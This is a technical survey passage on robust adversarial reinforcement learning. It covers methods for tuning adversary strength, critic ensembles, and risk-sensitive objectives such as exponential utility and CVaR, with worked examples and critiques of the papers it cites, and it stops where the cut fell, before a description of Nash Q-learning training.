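Setting the adversary's strength has been a problem since about the start of deep adversarial training. Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, capped the adversary's output with a difficulty parameter that they tuned by hand. A high cap made the task too hard, while a low one made training proceed as if there were no adversary. They also updated both agents from the same batch of experience, which halves the number of episodes RARL needs. They trained their policies in simulation, then briefly on real hardware, a 50 cm rod between two motors, with one motor for each agent. They report better performance than the ordinary algorithm with and without disturbances, including after changes of mass and knocks to the rod. A knock resembles what the adversary's motor could do, so the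 knock test is grade 2 or 3, depending on the knock's force.

### Adjusting the strength during training

A hand-tuned cap needs a new search for each task. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, tried to automate it. Their adversary doesn't push the robot directly. The robot carries out a blend of the two agents' actions,

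$$(1-\epsilon)\,a + \epsilon\,\bar a,$$

where $a$ comes from the protagonist and $\bar a$ from the adversary. If the protagonist asks for 1 and the adversary for −1, the robot does 0.98 with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 0.6 with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

The first comparison was between those two fixed weights. The strong adversary clearly lowered performance in the training environment for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but most policies trained against it lost less performance when the robot's mass changed. The weak adversary barely lowered training performance but improved robustness less. Between the two weights, performance generally fell as the weight rose, though not smoothly, so one or two trials aren't enough to find the right setting.

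Their method, A2P, starts at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and updates the weight during training. It measures the distance between the two agents' actions and compares it with a running average. According to the formula, the weight rises when the actions are closer together than usual and falls when they are further apart. This makes some sense, since the size of the disturbance is $\epsilon$ times that distance. (The accompanying explanation has it the other way round, with weaker attacks when the actions are close.)

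Liu and colleagues tested the policies on four robots, each with 121 combinations of mass and friction, and averaged 160 results per combination. A2P did better than the ordinary algorithm and the fixed-weight adversary on all four robots, most clearly on Hopper and Walker, though the paper shows this comparison only as heat maps. This is mostly grade 4 because the adversary altered actions, while the test changed mass and friction.

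It is less clear that the gain comes from adapting the weights. The paper also varies $\beta$, the share of the old value that the running average keeps at each update. With $\beta = 1$, the average stays at its starting value of zero, so the formula as written can only reduce the weight. The Hopper score was still 2,972, compared with 3,043 at the recommended $\beta = 0.5$, with standard deviations around 500. A mild disturbance that fades out may therefore work almost as well. However, adaptive weights beat randomly chosen ones in a separate comparison.

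### Making the adversary more rational over time

QARL, the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, leaves the adversary's force alone and controls how well it chooses. The adversary picks each action with a probability proportional to

$$\exp(\text{harm}/\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is now a temperature. Suppose one push would lower the protagonist's return by 2 and another by 1. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the more harmful push 52% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. At a temperature of 1 it does so 73% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. Game theorists call the solution of such a game a quantal response equilibrium. As the temperature falls to zero, it turns into a Nash equilibrium.

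Training starts at a high temperature, where the adversary's pushes are strong but nearly random. After each round, the algorithm lowers the typical temperature, but only as far as it can without the protagonist's average return dropping below a threshold the designer sets. By the end, the adversary should be as dangerous as RARL's, but the protagonist has had time to learn the basic task.

The main test covered 15 control tasks with ten seeds. The comparison included MixedNE-LD, which uses Langevin dynamics, and two methods that raise the adversary's force during training. CAT raises it on a fixed schedule, while the force curriculum uses an automatic schedule like QARL's. The figures are changes relative to SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

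| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Performance seems to mean the return against a new adversary trained against the finished protagonist, which is grade 2. However, the discussion also calls it nominal performance. Robustness is the average return without an adversary over varied masses and frictions, so it mixes grades 2 and 4.

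In a rarer grade 3 test, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze while the adversary blew wind at it from the side. RARL settled on a poor policy. The QARL robot learned to anchor itself with one leg and walk with the others, and it still coped with wind at four times the training strength. Of the other methods, only the force curriculum sometimes managed that.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, do without a schedule. Their adversary maximises a ratio,

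$$\frac{\text{total cost to the protagonist}}{\text{total squared push}},$$

while the protagonist minimises its cost as usual. If the adversary doubles every push, the denominator quadruples, so the change pays only if the cost more than quadruples. Taken literally, the ratio also favours an adversary that hardly pushes at all, because even a calm episode costs something and the denominator goes to zero. The working version avoids this. It divides the gradients of the cost and of the squared push by their average estimated totals in the current batch of experience, plus 1, which roughly amounts to adding 1 to the top and bottom of the ratio.

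On a simulated cart balancing a two-part pole, this method had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force, including one above the training limit (grade 3). It also had the lowest cost in 8 of 9 combinations of masses, even though the adversary had never changed the masses (grade 4). Its advantage was smaller with a simpler pole. Lee and Lee don't claim a formal guarantee, and the evidence is limited to two pendulum tasks.

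### Five estimates instead of one

Even a well-regulated adversary keeps changing, and the protagonist's value estimates have to chase it. Researchers call the neural network that produces these estimates a critic. UACER, which Wu and colleagues published in December 2025, gives each agent five critics with different starting values and randomly assigned activation functions. It then combines their estimates as

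$$Q = \text{mean} + \beta \times \text{standard deviation}.$$

The standard deviation measures how much the critics' estimates differ. The weight $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. If the five critics estimate an action's return at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the combined value is 13.6 at the start and 12.3 at the end. The agents therefore favour actions whose value is still uncertain early in training.

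This is unusual, since ordinary algorithms tend to take the lowest estimate to offset critics' tendency to overestimate. Wu and colleagues argue that combining pessimistic estimates with an adversary makes the protagonist too conservative to learn, and three pessimistic versions did worse in their tests.

UACER builds on QARL and was compared with earlier methods on four tasks, with five seeds each. The table gives the protagonist's return against a newly trained adversary (grade 2).

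| Method | Cartpole | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 258 ± 50 | 14 ± 16 | 268 ± 52 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 ± 0 | 233 ± 42 | 15 ± 14 | 227 ± 54 |
| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 229 ± 24 | 10 ± 10 | 193 ± 14 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 254 ± 47 | 9 ± 8 | 293 ± 42 |
| UACER | 335 ± 7 | 342 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 | 313 ± 30 |

UACER has the highest average on every task, by a wide margin on the first three. On Cheetah, its lead over QARL is well within the spread. The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but the standard error of five non-negative scores can't exceed their mean, so they are probably standard deviations. On Cartpole, where the protagonist earns a reward only when the pole is nearly upright, RARL's wide spread suggests that most of its runs scored close to zero and one or two did well.

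QARL's advantage over RARL largely disappears here. Its average is slightly higher on two tasks and slightly lower on the other two, even though Wu and colleagues used QARL's published code. The earlier test still counts as evidence because it covered more tasks and twice as many seeds, but the size of the benefit evidently depends on the task.

Training was also steadier with UACER on some tasks. Wu and colleagues measured the average percentage drop in return from one evaluation to the next. On Cartpole, the drop was 17% with UACER and 56% with RARL. On Hopper, the two were nearly equal, at 28% and 30%, and on Cheetah UACER was slightly less steady than RARL.

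The theoretical claims are weaker than the results. Wu and colleagues state that UACER inherits a guarantee of convergence to a Nash equilibrium from RARL and its successors, but earlier in the paper they cite Zhang, Hu and Başar as proof that RARL is inherently unstable. Their own theorem assumes that each critic's estimate is correct on average, an assumption that a constantly changing adversary makes doubtful.

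### One opponent or many

A protagonist can also learn to beat one particular adversary and no others. Suppose a robot can brace for a push from the left, brace for a push from the right, or take a low stance.

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 10 | −10 |
| Brace right | −10 | 10 |
| Low stance | 6 | 6 |

A robot trained against an adversary that always pushes from the left learns to brace left, and falls when an opponent first pushes from the right. If the adversary keeps learning, it switches sides and the robot follows, so the final policy depends on where in this cycle training stops. Alternating training can miss the most robust policy, a low stance, because it is never the best reply to an adversary that always pushes from one side.

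Vinitsky and colleagues replaced the single adversary with a population of adversaries, each started from different random parameters, and drew one at random for each training episode. If half of the adversaries push from one side and half from the other, either brace averages 0 and the low stance averages 6, so an ordinary learning algorithm learns the low stance.

The protagonist now maximises its average over the population rather than its worst case, so the method depends on the adversaries staying different. If nine out of ten end up pushing from the left, bracing left averages 8 and the robot has the same problem as before. Each adversary also learns from only a share of the episodes.

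Vinitsky and colleagues found that new adversaries could easily exploit a policy trained against only one. Training against a population of adversaries made policies more robust and improved their performance in conditions outside training, whereas a single adversary had hardly helped on the grid of masses and frictions. Most of the tests with changed physics are grade 4, because the adversaries could only add to the robot's motor commands.

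However, the population did only about as well as domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random and has no adversary, so only the policy has to converge. Domain randomisation also beat RARL in the benchmark by Zouitine and colleagues.

Domain randomisation has its own weaknesses. The designer has to know which settings will vary and by how much. The policy also gets little practice with rare combinations of settings, for the same reason that random pushes seldom produce a damaging sequence. Comparisons can also favour randomisation. If mass and friction vary both in randomised training and in the test, the test is grade 2 for randomisation and grade 4 for an adversary that only pushed. Lee and Lee's results on the two-part pole are a counter-example, since domain randomisation was their non-adversarial reference.

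*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tests 17 robust algorithms, including RARL and domain randomisation, under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. Robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The kind of change a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well. The comparison does not include RRL-Stack, A2P, QARL, UACER or adversary populations, so the five-seed table by Wu and colleagues remains the closest thing to a common test for the curricula and the critic ensemble.

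## How an adversary is made to seek variance

In most of these methods, the adversary tries to lower the protagonist's average return, which can leave the returns just as steady or even make them steadier. Suppose an adversary can choose between a calm market, where the protagonist earns a certain 1, and a volatile one, where the protagonist gains 5 or loses 2.6 with equal probability. The volatile market pays 1.2 on average, so an adversary that minimises the average chooses the calm one. A cautious trader would prefer the certain 1, so the volatile market harms that trader more. An adversary learns to choose the volatile market only if its objective rewards variability in the protagonist's returns.

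Researchers have used two different quantities in that objective, both called variance. Return variance is the spread of one policy's returns from episode to episode, while ensemble variance is the disagreement among several value estimates trained in parallel. Gao and colleagues use both in RA3-Q, their practical trading algorithm.

### Spread and disagreement

Suppose an action pays 20 or −20 with equal odds, and the agent has trained ten value estimates on thousands of tries each. All ten are close to 0, so the ensemble variance is almost zero, while the return variance is 400. Now suppose the agent has never tried another action, which always pays 5. Its return variance is zero, but its ten estimates still have their random starting values and may differ widely.

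Early in training, ensemble variance is related to return variance and can serve as a proxy for it, but it shrinks as the agent learns. If each estimate were a plain average of $n$ independent returns with variance $\sigma^2$, the ensemble variance would be about $\sigma^2/n$. For the action that pays 20 or −20, that is 4 after 100 tries and 0.04 after 10,000.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, separate the two with the law of total variance. If $Z$ is the return and $M$ is the unknown true model of the environment, then

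$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid M)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[Z\mid M]\big).$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two markets. In one, it earns 0 or 10 with equal odds. In the other, it always earns 15. The variances within the markets are 25 and 0, so the first term is 12.5. The means are 5 and 15, so the second term is 25, and the total is 37.5. With more data, the agent can learn which market it is in, which removes the second term but not the spread within the first market.

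Their method is for cars at intersections without traffic lights. Several neural networks each learn a whole distribution of returns, and the strictness of a safety filter depends on how uncertain the networks are. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, also treat the two sources of risk together, and note that earlier work had studied them separately.

### An adversary that seeks disagreement

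In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and colleagues used ensemble variance. Each agent has a neural network with $k$ output branches, and each branch gives its own estimate $Q^i$ of an action's value. The disagreement about action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_k[Q(s,a)] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(Q^i(s,a)-\bar Q(s,a)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average of the $k$ estimates. During training, the protagonist and the adversary choose actions by the adjusted values

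$$\hat Q_P = Q_P - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_P], \qquad \hat Q_A = Q_A + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_A].$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's, so $Q_A$ estimates how much an action harms the protagonist. Pan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and $k$ to 10.

Suppose the protagonist has three branches instead of ten, and its estimates are 9, 10 and 11 for staying in lane and 4, 11 and 18 for overtaking. Overtaking has the higher average, but its variance is 32.7, compared with 0.67 for staying in lane. The adjusted values are 7.7 for overtaking and 9.9 for staying in lane, so the protagonist stays in lane. The result depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the averages by ten and the variances by a hundred.

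The variance term gives the adversary an exploration bonus for actions whose effects are still uncertain, some of which turn out to be damaging. Once the ten estimates for an action agree, the bonus disappears, even if the action makes the protagonist's returns vary widely. The variance terms affect only which actions the agents try in training, not the values they learn. The trained protagonist chooses actions by the plain average of its branches.

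Pan and colleagues tested this in TORCS, a racing simulator. The protagonist saw camera images of an oval track and chose among nine combinations of steering and acceleration. It received a small reward for progress along the road and a penalty of 2.5 for crashing or getting stuck. It drove alone for the first 550,000 steps, because it earned no reward when the adversary joined at the start. After that, the adversary took full control of the car for one step after every ten of the protagonist's.

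The table shows the average crash penalty per episode, so values closer to zero are better. The column headings describe the interference during the test.

| Training | None | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, driving alone | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, driving alone | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble with random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| The same, with the variance term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
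| Ensemble with an adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| The same, with both variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If each crash carries a one-time penalty of 2.5, the last driver crashed in about one episode in 25 under attack, and the first crashed more than once per episode. Against the adversary, the driver's variance term barely helped after training with random actions (−2.1 to −2.0), but adding variance terms to both driver and adversary helped a lot in adversarial training (−1.0 to −0.1). Because the driver began avoiding disagreement and the adversary began seeking it at the same time, the second comparison doesn't show which change mattered.

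The table doesn't show the spread between runs, and its caption calls the figures average best rewards, which may overstate every method's performance. For the last driver, both kinds of interference are at most grade 2, because the adversary could have taken any of the nine actions in training.

### Exponential utility

Return variance needs a different tool, and Gao and colleagues use exponential utility. It is easiest to start from its logarithmic form. For a random return $X$ and a coefficient $\beta$, let

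$$U_\beta(X) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big].$$

This is the certainty equivalent of $X$, the guaranteed return that is exactly as good as $X$. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025) uses the same formula with the sign of $\beta$ reversed.

Variance appears when $\beta$ is small. Expanding the exponential gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] = 1 + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[X^2] + \dots$$

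Since $\log(1+z) = z - z^2/2 + \dots$, the logarithm is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \tfrac{\beta^2}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}[X]^2\big) + \dots$$

The term in brackets is the variance. Dividing by $\beta$ gives

$$U_\beta(X) = \mathbb{E}[X] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X) + O(\beta^2).$$

A negative $\beta$ therefore penalises variance and a positive $\beta$ rewards it. The remaining terms are zero when returns are normally distributed, and *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) proposes a learning rule based on that case.

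At $\beta = -0.1$, the gamble between 5 and −2.6 is worth

$$-10\,\log\big(0.5\,e^{-0.5} + 0.5\,e^{0.26}\big) \approx 0.49.$$

Its variance is 14.44, so the approximation gives 1.2 − 0.05 × 14.44 = 0.48, which is close. The protagonist now prefers the sure 1, as it would for any $\beta$ below about −0.028.

The adversary gets the opposite return, which is −1 in the calm market and −5 or 2.6 in the volatile one. With a coefficient of +0.1, it values the volatile market at −0.49 and the calm one at −1, so it picks the volatile market even though this raises the protagonist's average. The two agents' values are opposites in each market, so this one-step game is zero-sum.

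Gao and colleagues print the objective without the logarithm, as $\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$, and state that it also expands to the mean plus $\frac{\beta}{2}$ times the variance. The correct expansion is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big] = \frac{1}{\beta} + \mathbb{E}[X] + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[X^2] + O(\beta^2),$$

with a constant and a second moment in place of the variance. The slip doesn't change which policy is best. The printed objective equals $\frac{1}{\beta}e^{\beta U_\beta(X)}$, which rises with $U_\beta(X)$ whether $\beta$ is positive or negative, so both forms rank policies identically. In the example, the printed form gives −9.05 for the sure 1 and −9.52 for the gamble.

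An agent that optimised the shortened expansion instead could prefer a smaller sure return to a larger one. At $\beta = -0.1$, the terms in $X$ give 10 − 5 = 5 for a sure return of 10 and 11 − 6.05 = 4.95 for a sure return of 11. The full exponential doesn't have this problem.

Like $\lambda$, the coefficient $\beta$ depends on the units. If the stakes are ten times larger, the gamble pays 50 or −26, with a mean of 12. At the same $\beta$, the agent values it at −19.1 and would pay 19 to avoid it. A value of $\beta$ that makes a trader mildly cautious with 100 shares can make it refuse almost any risk with 1,000.

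### What the learning rule optimises

A Q-learning agent sees one outcome at a time and can't compute $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$ directly. Gao and colleagues use a rule from Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, which applies a utility function to each TD error. With $\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$ and a negative $\beta$, a cautious agent updates its table by

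$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(1 - e^{\beta\delta}\big).$$

At $\beta = -0.1$, a TD error of 3.8 raises the cell by 0.32α and an error of −3.8 lowers it by 0.46α, so negative errors have a larger effect than positive errors of the same size. The adversary's rule uses $e^{\beta\delta} - 1$ with a positive $\beta$, so positive errors have the larger effect.

The cell stops moving on average when $\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta\delta}] = 1$, and solving this for $Q$ gives

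$$Q(s,a) = U_\beta\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big).$$

The gamble's cell settles at 0.49, where a win of 5 raises it by 0.36α and a loss of 2.6 lowers it by the same amount.

With more than one step, the next state's Q-value already contains its own $U_\beta$, so the rule optimises a nested quantity,

$$U_\beta\big(r_0 + \gamma\, U_\beta(r_1 + \gamma\, U_\beta(r_2 + \dots))\big),$$

where each inner $U_\beta$ depends on what has happened so far. Shen and colleagues define their objective in this nested form and prove convergence to it. Gao and colleagues cite the proof as showing that the rule optimises the exponential utility of the whole discounted return, $U_\beta(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots)$. In general it doesn't.

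The nested and whole-return values agree when $\gamma = 1$ and episodes are finite. With $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose nothing happens in the first second and the agent faces the gamble in the next. The nested value is 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.45. The whole-return value is 0.51, because discounting shrinks the stakes before the formula penalises risk.

Discounting scales the stakes of a gamble at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so judging the gamble by the whole return is like using the coefficient $\beta\gamma^t$. In the example, this coefficient rises above −0.028 at $t = 13$. If the agent must choose between the sure 1 and the gamble at time $t$, with nothing else at stake, the best plan at time 0 is to take the sure 1 up to $t = 12$ and the gamble from $t = 13$. But an agent that reaches $t = 13$ and optimises again from there uses the coefficient −0.1, so it takes the sure 1.

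The overview *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) calls a problem time-consistent if solving it again later leaves the original plan optimal. Whole-return objectives are often not time-consistent. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the optimal policies for discounted exponential utility as intrinsically non-stationary, so the best action depends on the time as well as the state. In *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) solve the whole-return problem step by step, but they need a value function whose risk level changes over time. An ordinary Q-table does not index values by time, so it may be unable to represent the best whole-return policy.

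The nested objective is a reasonable target in its own right, and it always has an optimal policy that depends only on the state. Mortensen and Talebi describe it as controlling risk locally, at every step, which discourages the agent from entering risky states even when the risk of the whole episode is acceptable, and they note that this can be overly conservative. A nested objective is also not a safe substitute for a whole-return one. In one planning experiment in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), where the goal was to avoid a total return below a threshold, a nested method did worse than a policy that ignored risk.

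Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, adopt the nested form deliberately and prove that two Q-learning algorithms for it converge. Their introduction distinguishes it from the exponential utility of the discounted return, but a later theorem equates the two. The theorem would need

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta G}]\big)^{\gamma} = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma\beta G}\big]$$

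for the return $G$ from the next step onwards, and by Jensen's inequality the left side is larger whenever $G$ is random and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. For the gamble, the two sides are 0.956 and 0.951.

The convergence proof by Shen and colleagues requires the slope of the utility function to stay between two positive limits. An exponential violates this condition, so they truncate the function. Truncation also prevents very large updates. Without it, a TD error of −100 at $\beta = -0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1 would lower a cell's value by about 2,200. An older rule by Mihatsch and Neuneier, which multiplies positive errors by $1-\kappa$ and negative ones by $1+\kappa$, meets the slope condition without truncation. It would value the gamble at $1.2 - 3.8\kappa$.

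The other problem is the amount of data. With rewards between 0 and 1, Mortensen and Talebi prove that learning the nested objective can require a number of samples proportional to

$$e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}.$$

At $|\beta| = 0.1$, this factor is 2.7 if $\gamma = 0.9$ but about 22,000 if $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a worst case, and a given market may be easier. Still, an agent that decides once a second needs a $\gamma$ very close to 1 to take the next hour into account.

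### The opponent inside the formula

A risk-averse agent already trains against an opponent of a kind, even if there is no second agent. The opponent can change the probabilities of the outcomes, but has to pay for it. If $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ the changed one, the price depends on the relative entropy

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero when $q = p$ and grows as the two move apart. For a negative $\beta$,

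$$U_\beta(X) = \min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \frac{1}{|\beta|}D(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

To see why, let $q^*(x)$ be proportional to $p(x)e^{\beta x}$. Writing out the logarithms shows that for every $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \frac{1}{|\beta|}D(q\,\|\,p) = U_\beta(X) + \frac{1}{|\beta|}D(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and vanishes at $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the opponent's best choice and the minimum is $U_\beta(X)$.

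For the gamble at $\beta = -0.1$, the weights are $0.5e^{-0.5} = 0.303$ for the win and $0.5e^{0.26} = 0.648$ for the loss, so the opponent raises the chance of a loss from 0.50 to 0.68. The mean under the new odds is −0.18 and the relative entropy is 0.067. The penalty for changing the odds is ten times the relative entropy, so the total is −0.18 + 0.67 = 0.49, as before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty becomes too large for the opponent to change the odds much, and the value returns to the mean of 1.2. As $\beta$ becomes very negative, the penalty almost disappears and the value approaches the worst outcome, −2.6.

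Shen and colleagues also treat risk aversion as a shift in probabilities, but they use the chance of winning that would make the plain average equal the certainty equivalent. For the gamble, that chance is 0.41. The opponent's 0.32 is lower because the opponent also makes a payment, which offsets part of the damage.

An example by Thoppe and colleagues shows how far the opponent can shift the probabilities. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can stay safe and earn nothing, or earn 1 per step with a 1% chance each time of falling into a state worth −100. An agent that ignores risk chooses the risky action because it values that action at 0.92 and the safe one at 0.83. Their risk-averse agent values the risky action at −47.6. For that step, the opponent weights the fall by $0.01e^{10}$ and staying by 0.99, so the agent evaluates the risky action as if the chance of falling were 99.6%.

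The formula also gives a floor on average performance when the odds change. For any $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[X] \ge U_\beta(X) - \frac{1}{|\beta|}D(q\,\|\,p).$$

If the chance of a loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the relative entropy is 0.020 and the floor is 0.49 − 0.20 = 0.29. The actual mean is 0.44.

The opponent can only reweight outcomes that already happen in training, because raising an event's probability from zero makes the relative entropy infinite. If the exchange never halts trading in the training data, risk aversion offers no protection against a halt. A designer can partly address this limit by letting a second learning agent push prices or volatility to levels that never appear in the data.

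### When variance is the wrong target

An unusually good episode raises variance as much as an unusually bad one. Suppose one policy earns 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the tenth. Another earns 2 in nine episodes and loses 8 in the tenth, much like an insurance seller. Both have a mean of 1, a variance of 9 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.33, but most investors would worry far more about the second.

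The exponential form does better than a plain variance penalty because its higher-order terms depend on which side of the mean the extreme outcomes lie. At $\beta = -0.1$, it gives the first policy a value of 0.65 and the second 0.41. Better outcomes also never lower a policy's exponential utility, but they can lower a score that penalizes variance. For example, a gamble with an even chance of 1 or 51 never pays less than a sure 1. The gamble has a mean of 26 and a variance of 625, so its mean minus 0.05 times its variance is −5.25, while the sure 1 scores 1. The gamble's exponential utility is 7.9.

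This matters even more for an adversary. If its reward were the protagonist's variance minus the mean, with the same weights, it would score 5.25 for offering the protagonist the chance of 51 and only −1 for offering the sure 1, so it would learn to offer the chance of 51. With exponential utility, that offer scores −7.9, and the adversary has no incentive to make it.

Tail measures avoid the problem by ignoring good outcomes altogether. The best-known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which RARL's designers applied to versions of a simulator. For the returns of a single policy, Li, Yu and colleagues write it as

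$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of worst episodes in the average and $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the return that a fraction $\tau$ of episodes falls at or below. At 10%, the CVaR is 0 for the policy with the occasional windfall and −8 for the insurance seller. Li and colleagues use CVaR because rare crashes hardly change an average but matter most to safety.

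CVaR also has an opponent, which can make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely without penalty. At $\alpha = 10\%$, it can raise the insurance seller's chance of a loss from 10% to 100%, while the entropy-penalized opponent at $\beta = -0.1$ raises it only to 23%.

CVaR ignores good outcomes, so it can favor a much less profitable policy. Suppose one policy earns 2 in nine episodes and loses 8 in the tenth, while another earns 200 in nine and loses 8.1 in the tenth. The 10% CVaR favors the first. CVaR also wastes data, since a 1% estimate from 1,000 episodes uses only the ten worst. Pan and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling may never encounter a rare catastrophe and that an adversary finds more of them, though those samples no longer reflect how often catastrophes happen naturally. The CVaR of a whole return can also be time-inconsistent, which *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision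 Processes* (2021) avoids by nesting CVaR.

### An adversary that avoids risky states

RACER, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses risk in nearly the opposite way. Pan and colleagues had encouraged the adversary to seek risk, but Wu and colleagues found that an unrestrained adversary kept their walking robot slumped on the floor. They therefore define risk by the robot's state and penalise the adversary for it:

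$$r_A = -\big(r_P + R(s)\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i R_i(s_i).$$

Each $R_i$ measures how far one quantity has crossed a threshold that the designers chose, and the $\beta_i$ are weights learned in training. For the two-legged robot, the quantities are torso height, uprightness and speed. If the minimum torso height is 1.2 and the torso is at 0.9, the height term is 0.3. With a weight of 1, the adversary receives 0.3 less than it would in a zero-sum game.

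Wu and colleagues say that the penalty suppresses attacks once the robot is in trouble. But $R(s)$ depends only on the state, so attacking less in a given step doesn't reduce that step's penalty. The adversary does better by not pushing the robot into trouble, or by letting it recover. In a comparison on the running task, weaker attacks in risky states gave higher and less variable returns than an adversary that ignored risk, while stronger attacks in those states destabilised training. These results seem to conflict with the driving results, but the setups differ in two ways. Pan and colleagues let their driver practise alone for 550,000 steps before the adversary joined, and a car in trouble is easier to rescue than a robot that has fallen.

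RACER's other change concerns the critics. The underlying algorithm, SAC, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. If an adversary drives the two estimates apart, the lower one may be far too low. RACER adds a penalty for disagreement to each agent's critic loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates, $S$ is their average size, $\delta$ is here a small constant, and $\lambda$ is 0.0001. So ensemble variance appears here as well, but as an error to reduce in both agents.

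As printed, the penalty is tiny. If the estimates are 10 and 20 and the training target is 15, the ordinary squared error pulls each estimate toward 15 with a gradient of 10, and the penalty adds about 0.00003. This seems too small to change training much. The results for different values of $\lambda$ look more like noise than a trend. On the two-legged running task, the average return over varied physics was 214 without the penalty, and 239, 264, 205 and 216 as $\lambda$ rose in steps from 0.00001 to 0.01, with standard deviations of about 50. Wu and colleagues do report that removing either of RACER's two changes reduced performance, and that removing both reduced it most, but they show this only as curves.

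The main results give the protagonist's return against a newly trained adversary, over five seeds (grade 2).

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but each lead over the best earlier method is smaller than its own standard deviation. The comparison omits the same group's UACER, which had reached 342 on Walker and 313 on Cheetah. Those scores are comparable because both papers report the same RARL and QARL figures for the two tasks.

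## What each agent must observe for training to converge

With exponential utility, each agent's goal includes variance, but the two agents still learn at the same time, and alternating updates can cycle or diverge. Nash Q-learning instead computes an equilibrium between the agents at every step from its current estimates, then updates the estimates as if both agents will keep to that equilibrium. Hu and Wellman first published the method in 1998 and gave an extended account in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003). Gao and colleagues extended it to account for risk in RAM-Q, the only one of their two adversarial trading algorithms with a convergence theorem.

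Unlike a RARL agent, a Nash-Q agent has to see its opponent's actions and immediate rewards as well as its own.

### Two tables and an equilibrium in every state

Each agent keeps two Q-tables over pairs of actions, one for its own returns and one for its opponent's. In any single state, the two tables together form a small game, which game theorists call a stage game. If the trading firm with the aggressive and cautious policies faces a zero-sum adversary, the stage game looks like this, with the firm's value first in each cell:

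| | Calm | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10, −10 | −8, 8 |
| Cautious | 4, −4 | 1, −1 |

One step of training then runs as follows:

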